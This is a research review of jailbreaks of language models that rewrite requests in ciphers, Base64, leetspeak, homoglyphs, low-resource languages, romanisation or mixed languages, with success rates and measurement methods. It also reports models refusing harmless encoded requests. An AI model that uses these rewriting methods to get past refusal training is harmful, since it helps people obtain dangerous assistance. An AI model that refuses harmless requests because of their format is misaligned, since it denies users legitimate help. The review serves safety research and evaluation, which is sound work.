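# How ciphers and language switching combine in jailbreaks of language models

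## Refusal training and the ways a request can be rewritten

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers who turn one into a chat assistant also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or an argument. Others keep its meaning and change only its written form, for example by putting it in a cipher, another alphabet, Zulu, or a mixture of two languages, and the model sometimes stops refusing. "Rewriting" here means any such change in written form.

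The written form of a request can affect whether a language model refuses it. This depends on how the model learned to refuse and on what it receives as input when someone types a sentence. A bilingual person, by contrast, who refuses to help with a burglary in English will refuse in French too.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of each document in a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters. It picks up languages, facts and file formats this way, but pretraining doesn't reward refusing. Refusal comes mainly from the much shorter training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a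 scoring system rewards the good ones. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes the version of reinforcement learning that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic used at the time, in which a second model scores the answers as a stand-in for human judgements of safety. Annotators then attack the trained model, which is called red-teaming, and the company fixes the weaknesses they find with more training or with filters on inputs and outputs.

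Most companies do not publish the proportions of this mixture. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for the institute's open model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning of the chat version used 2,152,112 prompts, of which three safety collections supplied 110,295, about 5%. In preference tuning, the same collections supplied 26,671 of 259,922 prompts, about 10%. The final reinforcement learning used general chat, mathematics and code. Even at a generous estimate of a thousand tokens per example, the safety material would equal roughly one forty-thousandth of the pretraining text.

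A small amount of refusal training is mostly enough on standard tests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. For the chat version, that rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and was 3.9% after all stages. In a variant that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on general chat, it rose to 55.7%. The released versions differ in several respects, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it fits the view that a model has to learn refusal separately from helpfulness.

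The safety examples are also less varied than the pretraining text. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, describe existing safety data sets as heavily centred on English. A model can therefore have abilities that its safety training doesn't cover, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called "mismatched generalization". In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a larger member of the same family, gave unsafe answers to none of 200 harmful requests in English but to 13.7% of translated variants. But Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed at or below 0.5% in both English and translation, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

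### From letters to bytes to tokens

Computers store text as bytes, usually in UTF-8, where an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, three. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of frequent strings, and the model receives a list of token numbers rather than letters. The tokenizer usually keeps a common English word as one token but splits a rare string into several short ones.

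Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, that tokenizers often break Hindi, Bengali and Arabic words into meaningless fragments because the tokenizers' vocabularies lean towards English. Writing the same words in Latin letters increases their overlap with the vocabulary, but it also introduces inconsistent spelling, which makes them harder to tokenize again.

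Every rewriting of a request therefore changes the list of numbers the model receives, even when a person can still read the request at a glance. "Recipe" is probably one token and "r3c1p3" probably several, and nothing in the numbers shows that they are the same word. A model can connect the two only if it learned the connection in training.

### The families of rewriting

A harmless request shows what each operation does.

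| Form | The request | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Give me a recipe for bread | | |
| Encoding (Base64) | R2l2ZSBtZSBhIHJlY2lwZSBmb3IgYnJlYWQ= | Every character | The exact text, for anyone who decodes it |
| Cipher (Caesar, shift of 3) | Jlyh ph d uhflsh iru euhdg | Every letter | Word lengths and word order |
| Character substitution (leetspeak) | G1v3 m3 4 r3c1p3 f0r br34d | Some letters | Most of the look of each word |
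| Translation (Hindi) | मुझे रोटी बनाने की विधि बताओ | Words, grammar and here script | The meaning, approximately |
| Transliteration (Hindi in Latin letters) | mujhe roti banane ki vidhi batao | Script | Language and wording |
| Code-switching (Hindi with English words) | mujhe bread banane ki recipe batao | The language of some words | The meaning and the Hindi grammar |

An encoding, such as Morse code, is a fixed public mapping of text to other symbols. A cipher is a rule that replaces or reorders letters, usually with a key. In the Caesar cipher, the key is the number of places each letter moves along the alphabet. Character substitution swaps individual characters for similar-looking ones, as in leetspeak. It can also use homoglyphs, which are letters from another script that look the same. Replacing the "a" in "bread" with a Cyrillic "а" leaves the word looking the same but changes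 its bytes, and therefore its tokens.

"Obfuscation" is a looser term. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups misspellings, dropped vowels and look-alike letters with encodings, as ways of distorting the surface of a text. Wei and colleagues extend the term to translation and even synonyms. Using it only for changes to the characters is clearer, since translation replaces the words.

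Transliteration writes one language in the script of another, and is usually called romanisation when the target is the Latin alphabet. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, distinguishes two kinds. Arabizi, the Latin-letter Arabic of text messages, has no single standard. "Give me a bread recipe" (أعطني وصفة خبز) might be written "a3tini wasfet khobz" or "e3tini wasfit 5obz", where the 3 stands for an Arabic consonant that English lacks. A model must have been trained on such text to understand it. ITRANS is a defined mapping between Devanagari and plain keyboard characters, so its rules are enough to recover the original script. The Hindi version of the request is "mujhe roTI banAne kI vidhi batAo", where the capitals mark sounds that casual romanisation does not distinguish.

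Linguists distinguish code-switching, which alternates languages between sentences, from code-mixing, which blends them within one, though Gupta and colleagues note that many writers use the terms interchangeably. In jailbreaks, the script matters more than whether the languages change between sentences or within them. Code-switching can therefore refer to any prompt in two or more languages, and code-mixing to the case where the inserted words are written in the script of the main language.

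### Which operations reach which scripts

Base64 works on bytes, so it applies to any script. It splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters. The English bread request has 26 bytes and becomes 36 characters. The Arabic one has only twelve letters and two spaces, but it also has 26 bytes and becomes 36 characters. The Hindi one has 74 bytes and becomes 100 characters, which is nearly three times as much to decode.

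The Caesar cipher and leetspeak, as normally defined, work on the Latin alphabet and leave Arabic script such as خبز unchanged. Someone has to romanise Arabic or Hindi text before applying them, so an experiment that compares ciphered Hindi with ciphered English adds romanisation as well as changing the language. Some ciphers also conflict with some romanisations. In leetspeak 3 stands for "e", but in Arabizi, a romanisation of Arabic, it stands for a consonant, so a text that uses both can be read in more than one way.

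### Measuring success and refusal

The most common number in this literature is the attack success rate, and it is less straightforward than it looks. Take a set of harmful requests, allow up to K responses to each, and let a judge (a person, a list of keywords or another model) mark each response as a success or a failure. The attack success rate is the share of requests with at least one success. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it counts goals and not attacks, so K matters a great deal. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

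1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each try has a 1% chance of success. Over ninety tries, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, though the attack has not improved.

The judge matters as much. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α).

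Suppose a rewriting works on 2% of requests, and the judge recognizes 90% of successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes. The reported success rate will be nearly 12%. This error is especially likely with rewritten requests, because they often draw replies that neither refuse nor help. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data, and gave them to Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. The replies suggest that the first method overcounted successes, since 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers reviewed merely translated the request back into English.

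A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. Measuring it doesn't require deciding what counts as harmful help, but it also doesn't show what the other responses contain. Bin Safi therefore sorts responses into answers, refusals, off-topic text and unusable text, and counts answers and refusals as engagement with the request.

Refusal rates on harmful requests have another blind spot, since a model that refuses everything in Base64 gets a perfect score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, send harmless requests on matching themes through the same rewriting and subtract:

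harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests.

In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When the requests were written in homoglyphs, it refused 99% of both, and the gap was zero. The results for harmful requests alone would make the model look safer. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful homoglyph requests but only 30% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.61.

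The gap between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests can shrink because the model refuses fewer harmful requests or because it refuses more harmless ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports both rates for standard Arabic and Arabizi. When the requests are in Arabizi instead of standard Arabic, Llama-3-8B's gap falls from 78 percentage points to 34, mostly because it refuses more harmless requests (49.6%, up from 16.0%). Qwen2.5-7B's gap falls from 85 points to 22 because it refuses fewer harmful requests (30.0%, down from 88.6%).

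### Composition and union

Early papers use "combined" for two kinds of attack. Composition applies several rewritings to one prompt. For example, translating the bread request into Hindi, romanising it and shifting each letter by three gives "pxmkh urwl edqdqh nl ylgkl edwdr". Union tries several rewritings separately and counts a success if any of them works. A union can never score below its best member, but a composition can because the model may no longer be able to decode the text.

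The best-known figure in the field is the 79% success rate that Yong and colleagues reported for low-resource languages against GPT-4. This is the rate for a union of attacks, which counts a request as a success if any one of the languages works. Zulu alone reached 53%, Scots Gaelic 43%, Hmong 29% and Guarani 16%, and no prompt mixed them. Four independent attacks with those rates would together reach 84%, so the figure is no evidence that languages reinforce one another. In the same year, Wei and colleagues tested both unions and compositions, which use several methods in one prompt. Their "combination" attacks are compositions that join Base64 to other prompting tricks. Their "adaptive" attack is a union of 28 methods, and it succeeded on all 32 test requests against GPT-4, while the best single method succeeded on 94%. Developers have long since replaced the models tested in both studies.

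Researchers who study rewritten requests ask three questions. The first is whether the effects of different changes compound, for example whether applying a cipher to romanised Hindi has a larger or smaller effect than the two changes would predict separately. The second is why safety training misses forms of text that pretraining covers. The third is what goes wrong between request and reply, as far as a model's behaviour and internal activations can show it. In the activations, researchers look for features such as a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity whose removal suppresses refusal. That work requires access to a model's parameters, so most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues and Bin Safi both decline to extend their findings to frontier models.

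## Ciphers, encodings and character substitution in one language

The simplest rewriting keeps the request in English and changes only its characters. For example, "Give me a recipe for bread" becomes "R2l2ZSBtZSBhIHJlY2lwZSBmb3IgYnJlYWQ=" in Base64. To reply with a recipe, a chat model has to recognise the format, recover the English words and answer them as a request. If the request is harmful, the jailbreak also depends on the model not refusing after it has decoded the text. A model can fail at any of these steps, and some failures, such as not decoding a harmful request, can be mistaken for safety.

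### Recognising, decoding and answering

Many Unicode characters that resemble Latin letters normally have another use, and a model may respond to that use and miss the message. Daniel and Pal (2024), in *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, sent chat models the question "Can you understand me?" in a range of such alphabets, most of which people can read easily. Llama-2-70B treated blackboard bold, the double-struck letters that mathematicians use for sets of numbers, as a question about linear algebra. Phi-3 Mini, a much smaller model, responded to the symbols that computers combine into flag emojis by listing countries. GPT-3.5 answered most of the alphabets with a Python program, which the researchers could not explain. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku handled many of the alphabets. These examples come from individual conversations and don't show how often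 the mistakes occur, but the mistakes with flags and mathematics have an obvious source in the text where those characters usually appear.

Decoding is the next obstacle, because a language model has to predict the decoded text piece by piece, whereas a computer program can decode Base64 by looking up each character in a table. The model can use its knowledge of English to guess. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, tested how much models rely on this knowledge. They encoded 20 harmless sentences with ten ciphers and encodings, then encoded versions in which random characters replaced the original ones. A lookup table would decode both equally well, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on the random strings by an average of about 23 percentage points, so part of their apparent decoding is informed guessing. Over both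 kinds of text, the two models decoded 45% of items in common formats such as Base64 and leetspeak, 25% in less common ones and 16% in formats that the researchers considered new.

A model may decode a request correctly and still not answer it. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early trials, models given only enciphered text tended to translate it into ordinary language and stop there. This is a sensible response, since someone who pastes in a line of Morse code may well want a translation. Researchers therefore usually place the encoded request inside a template, a few lines that name the format and ask the model to work with it. The template alone can also change a model's behaviour.

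### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested Base64 on 32 harmful requests. In plain English, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the time, answered none. When the requests were in Base64 and the prompt also asked for Base64 replies, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and refused 6%. The other 91% of its replies did neither, mostly because it could not follow the instructions. The stronger models had the same trouble with ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, where 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's neither answered nor refused.

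So a model could resist an encoded jailbreak simply because it did not understand the prompt. Wei and colleagues concluded that some weaknesses appear only in sufficiently capable models, and suggested that a future GPT-5 might follow ROT13 instructions that GPT-4 could not.

They also tested encoding the request and the reply separately. On GPT-4, encoding only the request gave 9% and encoding only the reply gave 6%, compared with 34% for encoding both. They argue that the form of the reply also matters because the words a model has already produced help determine whether it goes on to refuse. They considered encoding the request more important, but with 32 requests, the difference between 9% and 6% is a single request.

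Yuan and colleagues held whole conversations in cipher. Their prompts assigned the model the role of a cipher expert, explained the cipher and gave three enciphered examples of the assistant answering harmful questions. They took their test requests from a Chinese safety benchmark, 199 in each of eleven areas, and also translated them into English. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers, and human reviewers found its judgments on the crime requests about 96% accurate.

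GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to none of those crime requests in plain English, but to 73.4% in the Caesar cipher, 68.3% in ASCII codes (which write each letter as a number) and 55.3% in Morse code. GPT-3.5 could not produce a relevant reply in Caesar or Morse.

Much of this effect came from the prompt template. When the researchers replaced the harmful example exchanges with harmless ones, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 2.0% for ASCII codes. It fell to 25.6% for Caesar and 39.7% for Morse. They also tried a prompt that was described as cipher but written entirely in ordinary English. It drew unsafe answers to 70.9% of requests with the harmful examples, about as many as the real ciphers, and to 1.0% with harmless ones. Subtracting that 1.0% from the real ciphers' rates with harmless examples suggests that the characters themselves added about 25 percentage points for Caesar, 39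 for Morse and one for ASCII codes on GPT-4. These estimates are rough because the wording of the prompts also differed a little.

The study also has the earliest comparison between languages. Averaged over all eleven areas, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 72.1% of requests in the most effective English encoding, ASCII codes, and 45.2% in the most effective Chinese one, Unicode numbers. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's greater skill in English, but the encodings also differed. ASCII was the only real encoding they tried in both languages, and only 6% of GPT-4's replies to it in Chinese were usable. The plain-text prompt that was only described as cipher worked in both languages, with 70.9% unsafe answers on crime in English and 53.3% in Chinese, but it required no decoding. The experiment therefore can't show whether a given cipher weakens refusal more in one language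 than in the other.

### Decoding rates and attack rates

Some results from 2023 already showed that a model could handle an encoding and still refuse. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Claude 2 gave natural and relevant replies to 96% of requests in ASCII codes, and none of its replies was unsafe. Handa and colleagues measured both decoding and attack success on 50 harmful requests. They added a sentence to each request to nudge the model towards complying, and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of requests that the model decoded, followed by the attack success rate.

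| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, with the added sentence | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
| Base64 | 100% / 10% | 86% / 46% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 16% |
| Leetspeak | 92% / 24% | 92% / 48% | 72% / 44% | 6% / 72% |
| ROT13 | 98% / 24% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 6% |
| Word substitution | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |

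Word substitution replaces some words of the request with unrelated ones and lists the swaps. "Give me a recipe for bread" might become "Give me a lantern for gravel", followed by a note that "lantern" stands for "recipe" and "gravel" for "bread".

GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request, but the attack succeeded on only 10% of them. As Wei and colleagues had expected of a stronger model, it also decoded nearly all the requests in ROT13, which GPT-4 had been unable to decode a year earlier. The ROT13 attack succeeded on 24% of requests. A model that decodes a request can comply with it, but can also detect the harm and refuse. The outcome depends on whether its refusal training carries over to encoded requests.

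Handa and colleagues think developers had by then added the common encodings to safety training, which would explain why GPT-4o resisted Base64 better than word substitution. When Handa and colleagues reversed the letters of each word, a less common trick, GPT-4o decoded 94% of the requests and the attack again succeeded on 40%, which fits this explanation. But the training data are not public, and word substitution also differs from Base64 in leaving most of the sentence in English and stating its own rule, so the model never has to recognise a format. With only 50 requests, the difference between 10% and 40% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 24% and 40% might be.

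Attack success depends less closely on decoding than the GPT-4o column suggests, because the model needs to understand only the gist of a request. Gemini decoded no ROT13, and the attack almost never worked. Llama 3.1 8B, however, fully decoded only 6% of requests in leetspeak, yet the judge counted 72% as successful attacks. Handa and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models often recover part of a sentence and infer enough of the rest to answer it.

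A lenient judge could also produce high success rates even if models decode little of the text. Zhang and colleagues found that their own yes-or-no jailbreak judge marked 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plain-English prompts as successful attacks.

Encodings mostly hinder the attacker when a model refuses few plain-English requests, as with the two Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of the requests in plain English. Leetspeak raised that rate by at most six points, and Base64 cut it to 16%. On the 70-billion-parameter model, all three standard formats did slightly or much worse than plain English.

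Models have also become better at reading ciphers. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues could not get a random substitution alphabet to work even with more than ten examples in the prompt. GPT-4o later decoded 42% of requests in a scheme from Handa and colleagues that represents each letter by its position on a five-by-five grid. They describe the scheme as new, but it closely resembles the Polybius square of ancient Greece, so the model's training data may well have included something similar.

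### Refusing the format instead of the request

An encoding can also make a model refuse safe requests. Handa and colleagues tested for this by rewording their 50 requests to ask for something safe while keeping the alarming words. The highest rate of refusals or warnings was 16%, for Gemini with word substitution, though a model that can't decode a request is unlikely to react to the alarming words in it.

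Zhang and colleagues measured this directly by replacing up to 21 different Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes (homoglyphs) in 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones. They used a one-sentence template to tell the model that the request was encoded this way. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of which could usually restate the disguised text correctly when asked. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused and the resulting harm gap.

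| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: gap | Homoglyphs: harmful | Homoglyphs: harmless | Homoglyphs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

The four models refuse between 91% and 99% of harmful homoglyph requests. Four identical models would typically differ by about four points on a test of this size, so the eight-point spread is barely more than noise. When the harmful requests are in plain English, the models' refusal rates differ by up to 57 points. The models also differ widely on harmless homoglyph requests, refusing between 30% and 99% of them.

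Mistral-7B refuses only 38% of harmful requests in plain English, but 91% when they are written with homoglyphs. Its harm gap shrinks by 0.09, which is within the margin of error. For the other three models, the gap shrinks by more than chance would explain.

Zhang and colleagues' judge also counted replies that merely repeated the request or wandered off the subject as refusals. When models from two other families labelled a sample of replies, one classed 63% of these refusals as repetition or irrelevance and the other 49%. Leaving out the replies that repeated the request hardly changed the harm gaps for homoglyphs, so that comparison still holds. But many of the refusals in the table are failures to engage with the request, and the study cannot show whether the models had stopped detecting harm or had stopped acting on it.

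The encoded condition differs from the plain one in both its letters and its template. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a third condition that used the same template with a request in ordinary letters, so the model read a sentence announcing an encoded request, followed by plain English. The harm gaps below come from this separate run, which reproduced the earlier figures to within a few points.

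| Model | Plain request | Template, ordinary letters | Template, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The drop from the first column to the second is the effect of the template, and the drop from the second to the third is the effect of the letters. For Llama, the template accounts for 0.67 of the total loss of 0.84. One false announcement raised its refusal rate for harmless requests in ordinary English from 10% to 83%. The template had little effect on Qwen, and nearly all of its loss came from the letters. For Tülu, the template caused most of the loss, and the remaining effect of the letters is too small to distinguish from zero. For Mistral, the two effects were in opposite directions. Most studies compare plain requests with templated, encoded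 ones, so they would attribute all of these effects to the encoding.

The result also does not carry over from one encoding to another. Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings, but only two gave usable measurements on more than one model. All four models failed to read Base64, for example. The second usable encoding writes the request in Unicode's bold mathematical letters. Llama had refused almost every request written in homoglyphs, but with bold letters it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18. In plain English it had refused more than 90% of harmful requests, so bold letters made it refuse fewer harmful requests, but they also made it refuse far more harmless ones. Qwen kept a gap of 0.77, close to its plain-English figure. Mistral could not read the bold letters and refused every request written in them, harmful or not.

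The effect of character substitution on a model of this size therefore depends on the model, the particular characters and what the prompt says about them. Further safety training doesn't remove the problem, since in Tülu's case it improved the harm gap by about the same amount for homoglyphs as for plain text. With 100 requests per condition, differences below about 15 points are hard to tell from noise. Refusal rates for harmful homoglyph requests are also so close to 100% that the models have little room to differ.

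### Frontier models in 2026

Standard encodings now rarely work against the strongest models that researchers have tested them on. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with six fixed rewriting methods. Each method ran on 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An automatic scorer picked out possible successes, and Franco counted one as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. By this count, 80 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%).

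Only two of the six methods, Base64 and character ciphers, change the characters of the request. The others split it into pieces, add examples, or present it as role-play or an encyclopedia article, and the reported totals combine all six. Even if every success had come from the two character methods, their success rates would be about 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.1% for Fable 5. At least one of the six tries per request succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Wei and colleagues' 34% and 38% for Base64 come from a different set of requests and a laxer definition of success, but differences in method could hardly explain a gap this large.

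Two features of the study could make the models look safer than they are. The judges saw only the replies that the first scorer had flagged, so the count omits any successes it missed. Franco also sent only harmful requests, so the figures can't show whether the models recognised the harm in an encoded request or would have refused a harmless one in the same format. The methods were also fixed in advance, so the study doesn't test attackers who invent a new cipher or change it after each refusal.

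Attacks were much more successful when an attacking model could try many versions of a prompt and use the replies as a guide. These adaptive attacks succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. The successful prompts that Franco reproduces work by giving the request a respectable purpose, such as security training, and none uses an encoding. Robustness can also fall between releases. One-shot persuasion succeeded on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.6% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco did not test the encodings on Fable 5.1.

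Results from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest progress against jailbreaks in general, but none of them measures the success rate of encoded requests in particular. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI credits new training techniques for robustness. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

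## Translation, transliteration and mixing languages in one prompt

Unlike Base64, Zulu is a language people use to write to each other, so a model may have learned some of it from ordinary documents, and a translated request needs no template to name a format or explain a rule. But the amount of training text varies enormously between languages. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Swahili (0.0095%) and isiXhosa (0.0007%) both qualify, although the archive holds more than ten times as much Swahili.

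### Translation in 2023

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and labelled the replies by hand. For 79% of the requests, the attack succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. The equivalent figure was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Thai and Bengali, and 11% for Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi. No single language in those last two groups exceeded 14%, compared with 53% for Zulu and 1% for English. The same version of GPT-4 answered only 0.2% of the requests in Base64, an artificial encoding, far fewer than in Zulu, which has millions of speakers.

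GPT-4 also often failed to understand the requests. About two thirds of its replies in Hmong and Guarani neither engaged with the request nor refused it. In one case, it mistook a request for a computer script for one about the script of a play.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. Their best-known finding, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises it, is that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content, even when the user wasn't attempting a jailbreak. They also combined the translated requests with an English template of jailbreak instructions, so the success rates of those prompts reflect the template as well as the language. Marx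 and Dunaiski quote a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili from this study and contrast it with their own low rates. A rate that high probably comes from the templated prompts. If so, the contrast overstates how much models have improved against translation alone.

### Later tests of translation

More recent studies disagree about whether translation still works. *Global Security Blind Spots*, a company study by Welo Data of harmful requests in 79 languages, concludes that translation alone is often enough to get past a model's refusals. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) adds that differences between language families followed the availability of data, and that word order had no meaningful effect. Bypass rates for ten models, apparently from the same project, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, counting only requests that drew a safe answer in English.

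Marx and Dunaiski reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on MultiJail requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). But the study used only 47 requests, so a model that gave harmful answers to two of them could have a true rate as high as 14%. The result therefore rules out anything like GPT-4's 53% in Zulu, but not a moderate weakness.

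The largest study found that some models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent every MultiJail request in all ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million replies. A configuration is a model at one of four settings for the randomness of its output. The rate of unsafe replies was highest in English for 22 configurations: all 16 of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok's configurations gave unsafe replies to an average of 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the 2023 studies.

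The 22 configurations are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because some are different settings of the same model. The 16 Grok configurations probably represent four models, and the DeepSeek ones probably represent one. The reversal also appeared in 22 configurations on a second set of requests, with eight GPT configurations replacing eight of the Grok ones. The reversal is therefore not limited to one benchmark, but it isn't a fixed property of a model family either.

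Other studies show the same lack of a general direction:

- *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4% of plain requests in English and between 3% and 8% in nine other languages. Language mattered far more once the requests also used a published jailbreak technique, which succeeded on 15% in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali.
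- *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu.
- Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, had people translate 363 jailbreak prompts into Mexican Spanish. For text prompts, the success rate fell from 55% to 33% on Pixtral Large and from 18% to 11% on GPT-5. It rose from 31% to 36% on Qwen Omni and stayed at about 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts already used techniques such as role-play, which worked less well in Spanish, so the study measures how those techniques survive translation more than what translation does to a plain request.

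### Separating the model, the language and the request

An average success rate cannot show whether a model failed because it is weak in general, because the language is hard for every model, or because one request came out oddly in that language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

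P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] ),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Varies with | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is overall |
| β | Request | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Language | Difficulty that the language adds for all models and requests |
| τ | Request and language | Extra difficulty of this request in this language |
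| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| α | Request | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

The first four matter most to the argument. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero by definition. If α is 1, θ is 1 and β is −1, the language model replies safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. If Javanese adds 0.5 for every request (γ) and another 0.5 for this one (τ), the probability falls to σ(1), or 73%. A δ of 1, meaning that the language model is safer in Javanese, would bring it back to 88%. Grok's non-reasoning configurations have a low θ and mostly positive values of δ outside English, which is how the statistical model represents the English reversal.

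The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount would leave all predictions unchanged. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values are small. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that γ includes anything that affects nearly all requests in a language. The results also depend on using English as the reference language. When the team refitted the model with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest τ values shared about 55 entries on average.

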